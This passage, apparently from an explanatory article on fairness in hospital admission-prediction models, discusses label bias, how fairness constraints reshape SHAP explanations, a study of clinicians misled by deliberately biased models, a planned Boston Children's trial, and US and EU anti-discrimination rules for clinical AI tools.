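The error falls from 5 points to zero in both groups when measured against admissions, so a fairness report based on admissions would show complete success. But when the error is measured against need, it falls to zero in group A and doubles to 10 points in group B.

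Lett and colleagues decided against equalizing the groups' predicted admission rates because the predictions would then differ from the observed rates. This is a good reason if the observed rates reflect need, but not if doctors have been sending home too many patients from one group.

The false-negative rate can also miss doctors' errors. The researchers chose to reduce it because wrongly sending a patient home may do more harm than an unnecessary admission. But if a doctor wrongly sent a child home and the model also predicted discharge, the prediction is counted as correct. Reducing false negatives can still help an under-admitted group by flagging more of its patients, but the increase won't necessarily match the size of the doctors' error. Both methods would be more useful with a sound outcome label.

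### How fairness adjustments change explanations

A fairness adjustment can also change the importance scores that prompted the investigation. In *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, Anderson and Visweswaran (2025) compared SHAP rankings before and after an adjustment, using data on urinary tract infections in young children, serious bleeding in patients taking blood thinners, and reoffending. They trained four kinds of model on each dataset, then retrained them with a constraint that pushed sensitivity and the false alarm rate to be similar for Black people and everyone else.

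The constraint worked best where the original gaps were large, but it could make the models' predictions worse. In the infection models, the larger of the two gaps fell from 29–54 percentage points to 3–16, but the logistic regression's accuracy fell from 73% to 64%. The neural network's gap shrank because the model missed nearly every infection in both groups, and its sensitivity fell from 53% to under 2%. The bleeding models, which had little initial disparity and far more data, lost almost no accuracy.

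The SHAP rankings can change by different amounts in different groups. The researchers measured the change with a correlation that equals 1 if the order of the inputs stays the same. For the neural network that predicted infections, the correlation was 0.57 among Black children and 0.75 among other children. For the random forest, it was 0.96 among Black children and 0.86 among other children.

Anderson and Visweswaran's test doesn't support their description of many of these changes as statistically significant. The test can provide evidence that the old and new rankings are related, but a lack of such evidence doesn't prove that they differ. The infection models had only seven inputs, so even a correlation of 0.86 wasn't significant at the 1% level. Retraining the model without any constraint might also change the rankings somewhat, since equally accurate models can rely on different inputs.

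Even so, developers should repeat the whole comparison of weights after any adjustment. A smaller difference in importance doesn't show that they have removed an inherited difference, because the constraint may have shifted the model's reliance to a proxy feature. Multicalibration needs a separate check because it changes the predictions after the original model has run, so the original model's SHAP values no longer add up to the probability the clinician sees.

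### Does showing clinicians the explanation help?

Some hospitals might prefer to leave the model unchanged and show clinicians which inputs influenced each prediction, so that they can overrule it when the reasoning looks wrong. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. In the experiment, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed the cause of respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Their accuracy without AI was about 73%.

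The clinicians also saw a model's estimate of whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Half of them, chosen at random, were also given a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. When the model was reasonably accurate, the clinicians' accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points without the heatmap and 4.4 points with it.

The researchers also built models with deliberate biases, including one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. These models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. The heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, but didn't stop the bad advice from misleading the clinicians.

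A biased triage weight would be even harder to notice. An explanation for one Black child might show that a non-urgent score lowered the log-odds of admission by 2.0. That could look reasonable, because a non-urgent score should lower the prediction. The doctor couldn't tell from this chart that the same score would lower the log-odds by only 1.4 for a similar white child. Only a comparison across many patients can reveal the difference, so the developer has to make that comparison before the model reaches the clinic.

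The study used heatmaps and written cases, so a list of SHAP values might have a different effect in a real emergency department. But hospitals shouldn't rely on explanations to guard against inherited bias without evidence that clinicians can use them that way.

### A planned trial in Boston

*Effect of Predictive Model on ED Physician Assessments of Patient Disposition* (NCT06434220), a Boston Children's Hospital trial, will test how a fairness adjustment affects doctors' judgements. Staff already use the hospital's standard admission model to coordinate beds. Ten emergency physicians will estimate whether current patients will be admitted, then estimate again after seeing a prediction from either the standard model or a version adjusted to reduce calibration errors within demographic groups. The physicians won't be caring for these patients, so their answers can't affect treatment.

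The trial hasn't started. The Boston Children's Hospital registration, last updated in April 2026, lists a start date of January 2027 and completion in September 2027. An earlier version listed a start date of May 2026.

In earlier work at the hospital, 66% of the patients physicians expected to be admitted were admitted, compared with 73% for the model and 86% for the two combined. The trial could therefore show that the predictions improve physicians' forecasts, but it again measures accuracy against the final admission decision. According to a copy of the registration on Syfrah (2024), the listed outcomes are the physicians' estimates, the model's predictions and whether the patient was admitted. If a physician correctly thinks a child needs a bed, then changes the estimate to match a colleague's mistaken discharge, the trial will record an improvement.

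The trial also can't show whether explanations help, because physicians will see importance scores with both models. It may show whether physicians respond differently to the adjusted model, although ten physicians from one hospital can't represent the range of physicians elsewhere.

### Legal duties in the United States

US hospitals have a duty not to discriminate when they use these tools. The federal health department (HHS, 2026) explains that Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". According to the Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*, the rule's main requirement is that covered organisations take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination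 when they use AI and other decision-support tools.

That requirement still applied in early December 2026. A court had struck down only the parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity, according to PRIA's *Court Strips Gender Identity Rules From 2024 Health Nondiscrimination Rule*. Records of the label comparison and the chosen remedy would help a hospital show what steps it took.

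A separate set of federal rules, for certified health record software, is about to become weaker. Since January 2025, developers of certified software with predictive tools have had to give users 31 facts about each tool, including its intended use, training data, known risks and performance, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Developers have also had to manage the tools' risks. The rules set no threshold for fairness, as the law firm Hooper Lundy notes, and they don't cover tools hospitals build themselves outside the certified software.

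A new rule, HTI-5, removes these disclosure and risk-management requirements. It takes effect on December 28, 2026, with a few provisions following on January 1, according to the Government Accountability Office's report *Department of Health and Human Services*. Hospitals must still comply with Section 1557, but will have less information from vendors to help them do so. A hospital buying an admission model should therefore use its contract to require details of the label, the treatment of missing outcomes and the results for each patient group.

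### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to take measures against them. For an admission model, this examination should include checking whether the label means the same thing in every group. These duties don't apply yet. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review lists medical devices among those products.

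The same amendment may make the necessary tests easier to run. A developer can't compare weights between ethnic groups without data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law treats as sensitive. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.
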